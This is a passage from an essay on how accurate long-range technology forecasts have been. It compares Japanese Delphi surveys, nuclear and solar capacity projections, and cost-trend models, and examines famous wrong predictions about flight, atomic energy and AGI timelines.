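| Mullins | 423 | 10 to 36 years | Event within 30% of the horizon | 33–37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | System ready somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

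Japan has the longest series of comparable forecasts. Since about 1970, its government has regularly asked many experts when they expect particular advances. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports how the forecasts in the first five surveys had turned out about twenty years after each one. The share of topics that had fully come true fell from 28 percent in the first survey to 10 percent in the fifth. Overall, about 70 percent of topics had come true at least partly.

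So the same experts were right either a fifth or more than two-thirds of the time, depending on whether partial successes count. The decline could also have causes other than worse forecasting. The surveys look up to thirty years ahead, so some topics were not yet due. According to NISTEP, the government institute that runs them, later surveys also included more basic science. The first survey's score may also be too high, because its graders scored topics that experts had expected to come true before 1991, and NISTEP added topics expected later only if they had already come true.

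HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* describes a stricter 2026 study of 167 transport topics from these surveys. About 25 percent of the forecasts were accurate, which is near the bottom of the range. Forecasts from the second round of questions, which should help experts correct one another, were slightly less accurate than those from the first (23.4 against 26.4 percent).

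The researchers also found that experts did worst with technologies just entering practical use, and better with laboratory research and mature products. Hybrid seed and wind turbines had their slow years at this stage, which is also when a forecast of the takeoff would be most useful. One of the researchers suggested that technologies at this stage often fail for economic reasons, and that it is hard to tell which of several rivals will win, as with battery and hydrogen cars.

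### How much the scores can bear

Muehlhauser wrote a thorough critique of the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker that employed him and had paid for the study. He wrote that nobody should draw major conclusions from the study, and that it is hard to learn much from any past exercise in long-range forecasting.

Many forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, experts predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. A grader who takes wide access to mean thousands of people would conclude that the early internet arrived on time, while one who takes it to mean billions would conclude that the forecast was decades too early.

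The 30 percent rule adds another distortion, because Mullins treated every forecast as the date on which something would first happen. A 1980 report forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual population was about 6.1 billion, and it passed 6.35 billion two or three years later. The forecast would easily count as correct under the rule, which accepts any date from 1994 to 2006, even though it overstated twenty years of population growth by more than a tenth.

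Muehlhauser's other objections are about what a hit rate means even if the grading is perfect:

- Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. A hit rate of 50 percent is good for someone who claimed even odds and terrible for someone who claimed near certainty.
- Nobody recorded what an ordinary educated person, or a ruler laid along the past trend, would have predicted. Without that, one can't tell a skilled forecaster from one who chose easy questions.
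- Most forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy, since nobody planned to check.
- The studies can't isolate the effect of a method. In Mullins's collection, nearly all the expert-panel forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the research organization RAND, so a poor score for panels may only be a poor score for that report.

He also doubted that old exercises resemble the forecasts a grantmaker needs today. He had a higher opinion of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments, which used precise questions with fixed answers. But the questions concerned politics and economics, and when Tetlock published the main results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts had come due.

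Two people can grade the same list of forecasts very differently. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who admires the futurist Ray Kurzweil, cited a Wikipedia list when he claimed that 86 percent of 147 of Kurzweil's predictions had proved correct or essentially correct. The software engineer Dan Luu graded that list as it stood when Diamandis wrote and got 7 percent. The other well-known futurists Luu could score did about as badly, with 3 percent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 percent for Patrick Dixon.

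Every futurist Luu had picked from Wikipedia did poorly, so Luu added some people remembered for good predictions and admitted that this could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 percent and the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent. But Caplan mostly bet against other people's rash predictions, and it is much easier to correctly predict that something dramatic won't happen than that it will. The percentages therefore depend on the difficulty of the questions as well as skill, which was also Muehlhauser's complaint about the larger studies.

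Luu's account of why Kurzweil failed also qualifies Albright's advice to extend trends. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual annual gain at the time at 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil extended a trend, but he exaggerated it and assumed it would accelerate. The better forecasters in Luu's sample knew their fields well. In Mullins's collection, forecasts that extended measured trends had a hit rate of 49 percent, the best of any method with a large sample.

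### Whether the error changes direction

Amara's law is about the direction of errors, so a falling hit rate is not evidence for it. When a technology is growing, a forecaster whose date proves too early expected too much, and one whose date proves too late expected too little. If the law holds, short-range forecasts should mostly be too early and long-range forecasts mostly too late.

None of these collections shows the reversal that Amara's law predicts. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. But that result combines all horizons, so the errors could also balance out if short forecasts erred one way and long ones the other. Mullins plotted the errors against the horizon, at least for horizons of ten years or more. With twelve extreme errors removed, the rest were spread about evenly around zero, with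 no trend. With them included, the trend line tilted slightly toward later arrivals at longer horizons, the opposite of what Amara's law predicts.

Expert panels were the exception. Of their 58 forecasts, 19 had come true, on average about six years before the predicted date. That looks like long-run underestimation, but the other 39 had not come true. Vague wording may also have made some forecasts look too cautious. For example, the 1964 experts predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

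The 39 missing events show a flaw in the whole comparison. An error in years can be calculated only for events that have happened, so the most overoptimistic forecasts are left out. Of Mullins's 423 forecasts, 152 were hits, 84 came true outside the permitted range and 187 had not come true. If half of the 84 came true early and half late, about 42 forecasts clearly underestimated change and about 230 overestimated it. This count is rough because some of the 187 predicted that things would stay as they were, but it suggests that overestimation is more common than underestimation at horizons of ten years and more, as it was for Kahn and Wiener at 33 years.

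### Arrivals that nobody predicted

A list of predicted technologies is nevertheless a poor place to look for underestimates. Graders can mark a forecast of human hibernation by 2000 as wrong, but they have nothing to grade if the forecaster never mentioned a technology that transformed the world by then. Kott and Perconti considered this a more profound limitation than the difficulties of grading, and thought that missing a technology was as serious as predicting one that never came. Their grading rule also hides overly cautious dates, because it counts a forecast for 2020 as correct even if the system was ready in 2005.

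Suppose a panel in 1990 names 20 technologies it expects to matter by 2010, and 8 of them do. Its hit rate is 8/20, or 40 percent. If 24 new technologies matter in 2010, including those 8, the panel foresaw 8/24, or 33 percent, of them. The studies in this section measure the first fraction. The second requires a list of every important technology that arrived, which no forecaster can supply.

This gap could explain the long-run part of Amara's law. Specialists have already heard of almost everything that will become important within a year. Over thirty years, many of the technologies that become important will have been invented after the forecast was made. Forecasters could therefore expect too much of nearly every technology they name and still expect too little change overall, and the shortfall would grow the further ahead they forecast.

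That would make Amara's law true of technology as a whole, but his sentence is about the effect of "a technology." Inventions missing from forecasters' lists don't show whether people underestimate a particular invention that is already on every list. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because a familiar technology can have an unfamiliar effect. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted in a report on disruptive technologies that the technology behind a disruptive event may have existed for many years beforehand. A forecaster can list a technology, predict its arrival correctly and still miss what people will do with it.

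Researchers could look for underestimates by checking whether old forecasts mention each technology on a list of those that mattered in 2020, compiled by someone with no interest in the forecasts. The result would depend on how finely the list divides technologies, such as whether a smartphone counts as one or five. A cleaner method is to grade forecasts that something will *not* happen. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study of mental health care that included nine developments experts expected within thirty years and nine they did not. The experts were right about 13 of the 18. Coin flips would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time.

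Besides their hundred likely innovations and 25 less likely ones, Kahn and Wiener also listed ten radical possibilities that they did not believe would happen by 2000, or perhaps ever. If any of the ten had happened by then, their forecast would have been a clear underestimate at a horizon of 33 years, but Albright's panel graded only the hundred. Forecasts of a quantity, such as the yearly projections of solar power, can also prove clearly too low.

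## Nuclear and solar power: projections wrong in opposite directions

For decades, official bodies have projected nuclear and solar capacity in gigawatts for specific years. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the capacity of one large reactor.) These projections are easier to grade than predicted inventions, because nobody has to decide whether a vaguely described event has happened. In the 1970s, agencies overestimated nuclear power at every horizon, and by more the further ahead they looked. Since the early 2000s, the best-known energy agency has underestimated solar power at both short and long horizons. The error did not change direction with the horizon in either case, contrary to Amara's law.

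### Nuclear projections for the year 2000

Nuclear power grew fast from the beginning. In 1955 the world had two power reactors with a combined capacity of 0.007 gigawatts. Capacity reached 7 gigawatts in 1965 and 92 in 1975. That year, Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* presented projections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The price of oil had recently quadrupled in less than three months. A reactor's fuel savings would repay its extra construction cost within three or four years, so if cost alone decided, nearly every large new power station from 1980 on would be nuclear. The reference case projected 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, close to 40 percent of the world's generating capacity.

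| Year | IAEA reference case (GW) | US Atomic Energy Commission's range (GW) | Actual capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 255 | 198–269 | about 115–130 |
| 1985 | 663 | 521–695 | about 230–265 |
| 1990 | 1,355 | 1,050–1,475 | about 370 |
| 2000 | 3,600 | 2,450–3,950 | about 370 (end of 2006) |

The actual capacity figures for 1980 and 1985 are rough estimates from electricity output, assuming plants ran at 60 to 70 percent of full power. The IAEA later reported that reactors generated 692 terawatt-hours in 1980 and 1,402 in 1985. The 1990 figure is the IAEA's projection from the mid-1980s, and the last one comes from *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007).

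The reference case was about twice actual capacity after five years, two to three times after ten, nearly four times after fifteen and about ten times after twenty-five.

Forecasters also revised their projections in response to the news. Between 1962 and 1971, forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980 rose from 40 to 151 gigawatts, then fell to 102 by 1974. In the 1990s, forecasts were too low instead of too high. Nuclear Engineering International reported that even the US government projections published in 1999 underestimated nuclear power in 2000. After the Chernobyl accident, forecasters had not expected reactors to receive life extensions and have shorter shutdowns.

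Part of the 1970s error came from overestimating electricity demand. Electricity use had been growing by 7 to 8 percent a year, and planners assumed this would continue for the rest of the century. At 7.5 percent a year, use grows sixfold in 25 years. In France, the 1973 report that launched the government's large nuclear program forecast demand of 750 terawatt-hours in 2000. The real figure was about 430, according to Global Chance, a French association of energy experts.

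The cost of American nuclear electricity also rose, by a factor of two or three according to Farmer and Lafond (2015) in *How predictable is technological progress?* They add that forecasts of that cost were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

Politics also slowed nuclear construction, as Goodman and Krymm had feared. They listed financing, licensing, public attitudes and governments' commitment as obstacles, and said they could not quantify several of them. By the early 2000s no reactor was under construction or on order in the Americas or Western Europe, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The future is changing*. Cost and politics are hard to separate, because a licensing dispute that delays a plant also raises its cost.

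Nuclear power reversed the slow-then-sudden pattern, growing quickly at first and slowing later. Its output grew by 24 percent a year in the 1970s, and its share of the world's electricity peaked at 17.6 percent in 1996, according to the campaign group WISE International.

### Solar projections that stayed flat

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the solar projections from each edition against the actual figures. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* reported that the projections had been too low every year since 2002.

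According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest data, then projected that yearly installations would stay about constant. If installations are growing by 29 percent a year, roughly the average pace from 2018, when they were about 100 gigawatts, to 2025, a flat projection is 22 percent too low after one year and 72 percent too low after five.

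The 2018 edition went further and projected that yearly additions would fall to 90 gigawatts by 2035 in its main scenario, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that commercial forecasters also did badly.

| Forecaster and year | Projected solar additions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
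| IEA, 2018 | down to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | at most 120–125 GW a year through 2024 | 553 GW in 2024 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124–157 GW in 2021 | in late 2021, the firm expected 160–209 GW for that year |

The 2024 figure is the IEA's first count, as reported in PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*. The 2025 figure is from pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The trade body SolarPower Europe put 2025 at 664 gigawatts, according to PV Tech. By either count, the world added more than six times as much solar capacity in 2025 as the IEA had projected for 2035.

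The agency projects larger and older quantities much more accurately. According to pv magazine, a study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar power were far too low. The record begins when solar power was already growing, so it can't be used to tell whether earlier enthusiasts expected too much too soon.

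Koomey's explanation is that the IEA's modelers treated government policy as the main cause of solar growth, and perhaps the only one, so that annual additions would stay constant if policy did. But the cost of solar panels has historically fallen by 20 to 25 percent each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose the world starts with 500 gigawatts and adds 100 a year for twenty years. Cumulative production grows fivefold, or about 2.3 doublings, and panels end up 40 to 50 percent cheaper. At that price, people would probably buy more of them each year. Koomey also suspects that the model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid could take.

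Unit size may help explain why solar costs fell and nuclear costs did not. By 1975, twenty years after the nuclear industry began, the world had about 200 power reactors, each a large construction project. In 2025 alone, the world installed about 1.2 billion solar panels, assuming roughly 500 watts per panel. Factories that make that many copies of a small product have far more chances to find savings than builders who complete a few plants a year.

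Policy still affects how fast solar power is installed. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), China installed nearly 370 gigawatts of solar power in 2025, more than half of the world's total. Developers there rushed to finish projects before the government switched from fixed tariffs to auctions in June, and installations slowed afterward.

The IEA's more recent projections start from a much higher level, but some are still flat. In the two main scenarios of the 2025 *Outlook*, solar additions average 540 and 650 gigawatts a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. In the lower one, pv magazine reported, additions stay at about the 2024 level, mostly because grids struggle to absorb more.

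In November 2026, the IEA forecast 3,600 gigawatts of new solar power between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). Over six calendar years, that averages 600 gigawatts a year, about what the world added in 2025. The IEA's record is no reason to expect this flat projection to be right, though it could be, since every S-curve levels off eventually.

### Whether a scenario is a forecast

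The IEA says in its defense that its scenarios are not forecasts. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* describes them as different possible futures for the energy system. According to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, some explore where a given set of policies would lead, and others work out a path to a target, such as net-zero emissions in 2050. If governments adopt stronger policies than a scenario assumes, higher capacity additions don't show that the scenario was wrong. The IAEA made a similar point about its nuclear projections in 2007, when it said that its job was "not so much to predict the future."

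The defense is partly right, because governments did strengthen their support for solar power, but it doesn't justify the cost assumptions. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compared actual solar costs with past projections by the IEA and by the models that inform international climate reports. Even in the scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest technical progress, the projected costs were consistently too high. Those scenarios already assumed strong policy, so stronger policy than expected doesn't excuse their errors.

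Wood Mackenzie and BloombergNEF also did offer forecasts, and theirs were too low as well.

### Forecasting cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond ask how well past costs alone predict a technology's future cost, and how wrong the prediction is likely to be. This is a simpler question than how much solar power the world will build.

Take the natural logarithm of the cost in year t and call it y(t). In logarithms, equal percentage changes are equal steps. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

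y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 10 percent one year, the forecast for every later year is 10 percent higher. The usual alternative is to fit a straight line to the logged costs and treat each departure from it as temporary.

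To make a forecast, average the last m yearly changes and extend that average τ years from today's cost. The error has a predictable size:

E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

In practice K also has to be estimated from the same m changes, which is why there is a fraction at the front. The τ term reflects the new shocks that accumulate each year. The τ²/m term arises because the forecaster can only estimate the drift, and a small error in that estimate matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. More history shrinks the τ²/m term but not the τ term.

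A forecast based on five past changes has a typical error of about 1.5 times K after one year, 7.7 times after ten and 14 times after twenty. With 33 past changes, the number Farmer and Lafond had for solar panels, the errors for the same periods are about 1.0, 3.7 and 5.9 times K. Real errors were somewhat larger because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a term to account for these runs, which roughly doubled the expected squared error.

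To test the model, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Three-quarters of these were chemicals or metals, and the rest included transistors, solar panels, beer and DNA sequencing. For each year in each record, they used only the six most recent costs at that point to forecast the cost in every later year, up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

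The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Up to eleven years ahead, the forecasts showed no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, the opposite of what Amara's law would predict, although few records were long enough to test this.

The choice of 53 technologies favors the method. Farmer and Lafond used each complete record to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster halfway through the record wouldn't have known. They report that leaving out some of the data hardly changes the basic results. Nuclear power is one of the 13 technologies they dropped, so the test can't show how well the method would have forecast a technology whose cost trend reversed.

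Their comparison of three energy sources shows why they don't assume that new technologies get cheaper:

- The price of coal, after inflation, has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend.
- Nuclear power began commercially in 1956, and its electricity has generally become two or three times as expensive.
- Solar panels had their first practical use in 1958, on a satellite. A watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, a 2,330-fold drop.

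The solar figure covers only panels, so it is not directly comparable with the nuclear figure, and the other parts of a solar installation have not become cheaper as fast. Even so, the two cost trends diverge widely. Farmer and Lafond used the solar record to forecast that panels would keep getting about 10 percent cheaper each year, reaching about $0.15 a watt in 2030. They gave a probability of about 5 percent that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price.

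### Cost trends against the energy models

Way and colleagues, including Farmer, applied a version of this method to the whole energy system, using Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two methods give similar forecasts while production grows exponentially. Solar energy has grown by about 44 percent a year for thirty years, so it doubles about every two years, and a 20 percent fall in cost per doubling means a fall of about 11 percent a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Their forecasts diverge if growth in production slows, because costs then fall more slowly under Wright's law.

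Way and colleagues also looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year and none was as high as 6 percent. The actual rate was 15 percent. Over ten years, the cost falls by 23 percent at the average projected rate, 46 percent at 6 percent a year, and 80 percent at the actual rate. A forecast published in 2010 that simply applied Wright's law was far more accurate than any projection the IEA or the modelers made at the time.

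The modelers often used Wright's law too, but they added limits. Many set a floor below which solar costs could never fall, and actual costs have already fallen below several of these floors. They also capped how fast the world could build solar plants. They had a reason for the limits, since a model that picks the cheapest path may otherwise switch to solar power implausibly fast. But they had little evidence for the particular numbers, and every limit pushed the projections toward less solar power.

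Solar power has continued to get cheaper since 2022. In its 2025 report *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds*, the IEA said that developers and buyers were benefiting from lower costs. Mercom India's *Global Renewable Capacity to Reach 4,600 GW by 2030* reported that in 2024 factories could make more than twice as many panels as customers installed. Such a glut can push prices below the cost of making a panel, so part of the recent drop may not last. Cheaper equipment doesn't guarantee growth in every renewable technology. The IEA cut its five-year growth forecast for offshore wind by more than a quarter, partly because US policy changed.

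Way and colleagues note that solar and wind power have spread about as fast as nuclear power did in the 1970s. A forecaster with only the adoption figures could not have told them apart, because early data don't show where an S-curve will level off. A believer in Amara's law would have expected both solar and nuclear power to disappoint at first and surge later, and would have been badly wrong about nuclear power. Solar costs fell while nuclear costs rose, so a forecaster who extended the cost trends would have bet on solar panels and against reactors, but only once builders had finished enough reactors for the rise to show.

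## Famous wrong predictions and how remembered cases are selected

Few people who believe in the slow-then-sudden pattern have read energy projections. Most instead know a handful of stories in which scientists said people would never fly, a great physicist dismissed atomic power, and investors gave up on the internet. These stories are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because several of the quotations have changed in the retelling.

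### Doubts about flight before 1903

Wilbur Wright was one of the best-known doubters. In a 1908 speech in Paris, reproduced on the website Aviation Quotations, he confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years." They flew in 1903. The evidence for the remark is his own memory seven years later, in a self-deprecating story he told while accepting a medal. The brothers kept building gliders after 1901, so he can't have held the view very firmly.

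The astronomer Simon Newcomb was a more serious doubter. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), he wrote that the answer depended on scientific discoveries nobody had yet made. Futility Closet's *Down to Earth* (2009) quotes his forecast that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would "carry nothing heavier than an insect."

Newcomb argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must hold up twice as much. Flying about 1.4 times as fast would make up the difference, because lift grows with the square of the speed. Newcomb knew that speed mattered, but he asked how anyone could then slow down to land without wrecking the machine.

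In October 1903 Simon Newcomb wrote that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could make a practical machine for flying long distances. In the same article, as quoted by Today in Science History, he thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would find natural forces to carry people "from continent to continent" faster than a bird, though people usually retell his prediction as a claim that flight was impossible. He was right about the century but wrong that known materials and machinery would not be enough, since the Wrights used wood, cloth and a gasoline engine. Their longest flight on December 17, 1903, covered 852 feet, which did not yet refute him on long distances, but they flew 24 miles in 1905.

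In October 1903, the *New York Times* mocked Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, whose airplane had just fallen into the Potomac River. The editorial reasoned that if a bird needed a thousand years to evolve easy flight, mathematicians and mechanics might build a flying machine in "from one million to ten million years." The Wrights flew 69 days later, according to the Experimental Aircraft Association's article *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*. The calculation reads more like a joke at Langley's expense than a forecast. Even Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*, which reprints the editorial as a mistake, calls Langley's machine a fiasco. Edwards (2025), in *In 1903, the New York Times predicted…*, gives the figure as "at least 10,000,000 years," which makes the editorial's upper limit a minimum.

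The line "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible," usually credited to the physicist Lord Kelvin in 1895, is best left out. Lists such as Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* give a year for the quote but cite no letter, speech or article. Kelvin did write in an 1896 letter that he had no faith in any aerial navigation except ballooning, but he was describing his own expectations, not claiming that other kinds of flight were impossible.

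Other experts were optimistic. An 1891 newspaper article, *War and Aerial Ships*, reported that the mechanical expert J. Elfreth Watkins thought a flying machine's speed would simply depend on the size of its propeller and how fast it turned. Langley had flown large unmanned models in 1896, and the US War Department had paid for the full-sized machine that failed. A reader of the technical press in 1903 would have found confident people on both sides, but only the doubters' remarks became famous.

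### Rutherford and "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about transforming one element into another at a scientific meeting in Leicester on September 11, 1933. Reports of his speech differ on how much he ruled out. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version in which anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. The London *Times* reported him as saying that one could not expect to obtain energy "in this way," according to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in the journal *Nature*, shortened his remark to "the merest moonshine." By September 13 the story had reached New Zealand, where the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) carried the heading "A theory exploded" and said experiments had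 proved such hopes to be moonshine.

The qualifications matter because Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Rutherford later explained that only about one proton in a hundred million caused a reaction, and that each reaction released about 17 million electron volts. If every proton carried a million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released.

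Rutherford also had some reason to be irritated. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* recounts that, after the lithium experiment, a Sunday newspaper told readers that the electrical power available to mankind "may be multiplied 160 times."

Rutherford was less dismissive of neutrons, which have no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus without being repelled. In 1936 he said that they opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to make slow ones using little energy. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately foresaw nuclear weapons and played down atomic energy to delay them. Badash and colleagues more cautiously report that around 1930 he told a British defense official that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country, but they can't tell whether this was idle talk.

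Physicists also disagreed with one another. Three American scientists backed Rutherford in the newspapers, while Ernest Lawrence, who was building particle accelerators in California, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship." In 1934 Albert Einstein was pessimistic, but the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons would be enough. There had also been three decades of optimism. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether disks of radium would soon light bicycles, a suggestion hardly anybody quotes today.

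The discovery that made atomic power possible surprised nearly everyone. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the "remoter" the goal of using their energy seemed. Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 after reading about Rutherford's speech, according to the Nuclear Museum, and had patented the idea. In late December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw a patent, because the elements he had thought promising had not worked. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson 2015) calls this "totally unexpected." A month later, Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

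### The internet after 2000

The Nasdaq stock index, which included many internet companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Internet use kept growing, from about half of American adults in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005, according to Pew Research Center surveys. People who cite the crash as the internet's slow period are therefore describing share prices rather than adoption. Investors had expected too much too soon, which fits the claim that people overestimate technological change in the short run.

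The best-known dismissals of the internet came before the dot-com crash. The astronomer Clifford Stoll ridiculed online shopping and electronic newspapers in *Newsweek* in 1995. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. He underestimated the internet's effect about seven years out, during a boom in which investors were overestimating it. So people were wrong about the internet in opposite directions at the same time, and its history doesn't show one general mood that swung from hope to disappointment.

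Advocates of other technologies still use the story. Gerard complains that people compare Bitcoin with the early internet only to excuse Bitcoin's failure to catch on. A reader of his article likened this to medical cranks pointing out that scientists also mocked Galileo.

### Forty successes out of forty

Suppose 100 technologies all start slowly, and 40 eventually surge while 60 fade. A historian who studies only the 40 successes will find that all of them started slowly. But someone watching one of the 100 during its slow start has only a 40 percent chance of seeing it surge. The historian's figure is the share of successes that started slowly, so it doesn't measure how likely a slow starter is to succeed.

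The 40 percent is the chance that a technology will *ever* surge. If 40 of 100 technologies surge, one each year for 40 years, the chance that a given technology surges in the first five years is only 5 percent. After twenty years, 20 have surged and 20 of the remaining 80 still will. If an observer can't tell which ones, the chance that any one of them will ever surge has fallen to 25 percent. A long disappointment would then be mild evidence against an eventual surge. This result depends on the assumed timing of the surges, but the stories give no reason to assume a more favorable pattern.

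If experts doubted 100 technologies and 40 of them succeeded, the experts would have been right 60 times. Writers rarely repeat such correct doubts, because a technology that fails as predicted is unsurprising. In 2013 the bioinformatician Ari Allyn-Feuer wrote that the original design for the Hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger pods in near-vacuum tubes, would not work, and the companies that tried it later abandoned its main elements. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists this forecast as evidence of Allyn-Feuer's good judgment. The forecast is also a selected example, and Allyn-Feuer admits that other predictions turned out less well. Newcomb's mistake, by contrast, was already a standard story by 1911, when Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* opened with it.

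Knowing the outcome distorts judgment even when the record is complete. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, including a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with several possible outcomes. He told some readers that a particular outcome had happened and asked how likely they would have thought it without being told. They gave it a higher probability than readers who were told no outcome, and considered the facts that pointed toward it more relevant, whether or not it was the true outcome. Someone who knows that the Wrights succeeded will likewise notice the promising gliders of 1902 and wonder how anybody missed them. The same person might find Newcomb's argument about weight and wing area obviously correct if every airplane had failed.

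### Clarke's two failures

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew the best-known general argument from these stories. In "Hazards of Prophecy," part of his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, he distinguished two mistakes. A failure of nerve happens when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply, as Newcomb did with flight. A failure of imagination happens when a vital fact is still unknown, as fission was when Rutherford spoke.

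This distinction is useful whether such mistakes are common or rare. Someone could have corrected Newcomb in 1903 by pointing to better engines, but nobody could have cited uranium to correct Rutherford in 1933 because fission had not yet been discovered.

Clarke's first law holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. That is a claim about frequency, which a collection of errors can't support. Testing it would require counting correct denials too, such as the Paris Academy of Sciences' announcement in 1775 that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines. People can also cite famous errors in support of any cause. *Historical Perspective*, on a website named after an eighteenth-century wheel whose inventor claimed perpetual motion, retells Newcomb's error at length.

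Clarke's own lists partly correct for the way remembered cases are selected. His list of inventions that people had long expected includes cars and submarines, but also immortality, invisibility and levitation, which have not arrived.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the stories of famous wrong predictions to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argued against waiting for a clear sign before working on AGI's dangers.

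The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which students filled out questionnaires while smoke entered the room. A student alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but one sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 percent of the time. A fire alarm works, in Yudkowsky's account, because everybody then knows that everybody else knows, and nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no such signal for AGI. His reasons were roughly these:

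- Progress depends on the people who know the most, so anyone outside the leading project will find out late.
- Researchers judge difficulty by today's tools, and what takes them months now will be easy in a few years.
- Scientists have missed breakthroughs that were close. He cited Wright's fifty years and wrote that Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before building one.

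The Fermi example needs correcting because, by Szilard's later account, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent, so he did not consider it impossible. He changed his mind within weeks, after experiments in March 1939 showed that fission released neutrons. Yudkowsky also mentions a fifty-year forecast by Fermi but says he lost the citation, so it is better left out. He also describes Rutherford as dismissing power from fission, which was discovered five years after Rutherford's speech.

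Even with these corrections, fission is still a well-documented case in which leading experts saw no route to a technology shortly before one appeared, so expert doubt does not rule out a breakthrough soon. But Yudkowsky also writes that key technologies "very often" still seem decades away five years before they arrive. He supports this claim about frequency with two examples, flight and nuclear energy.

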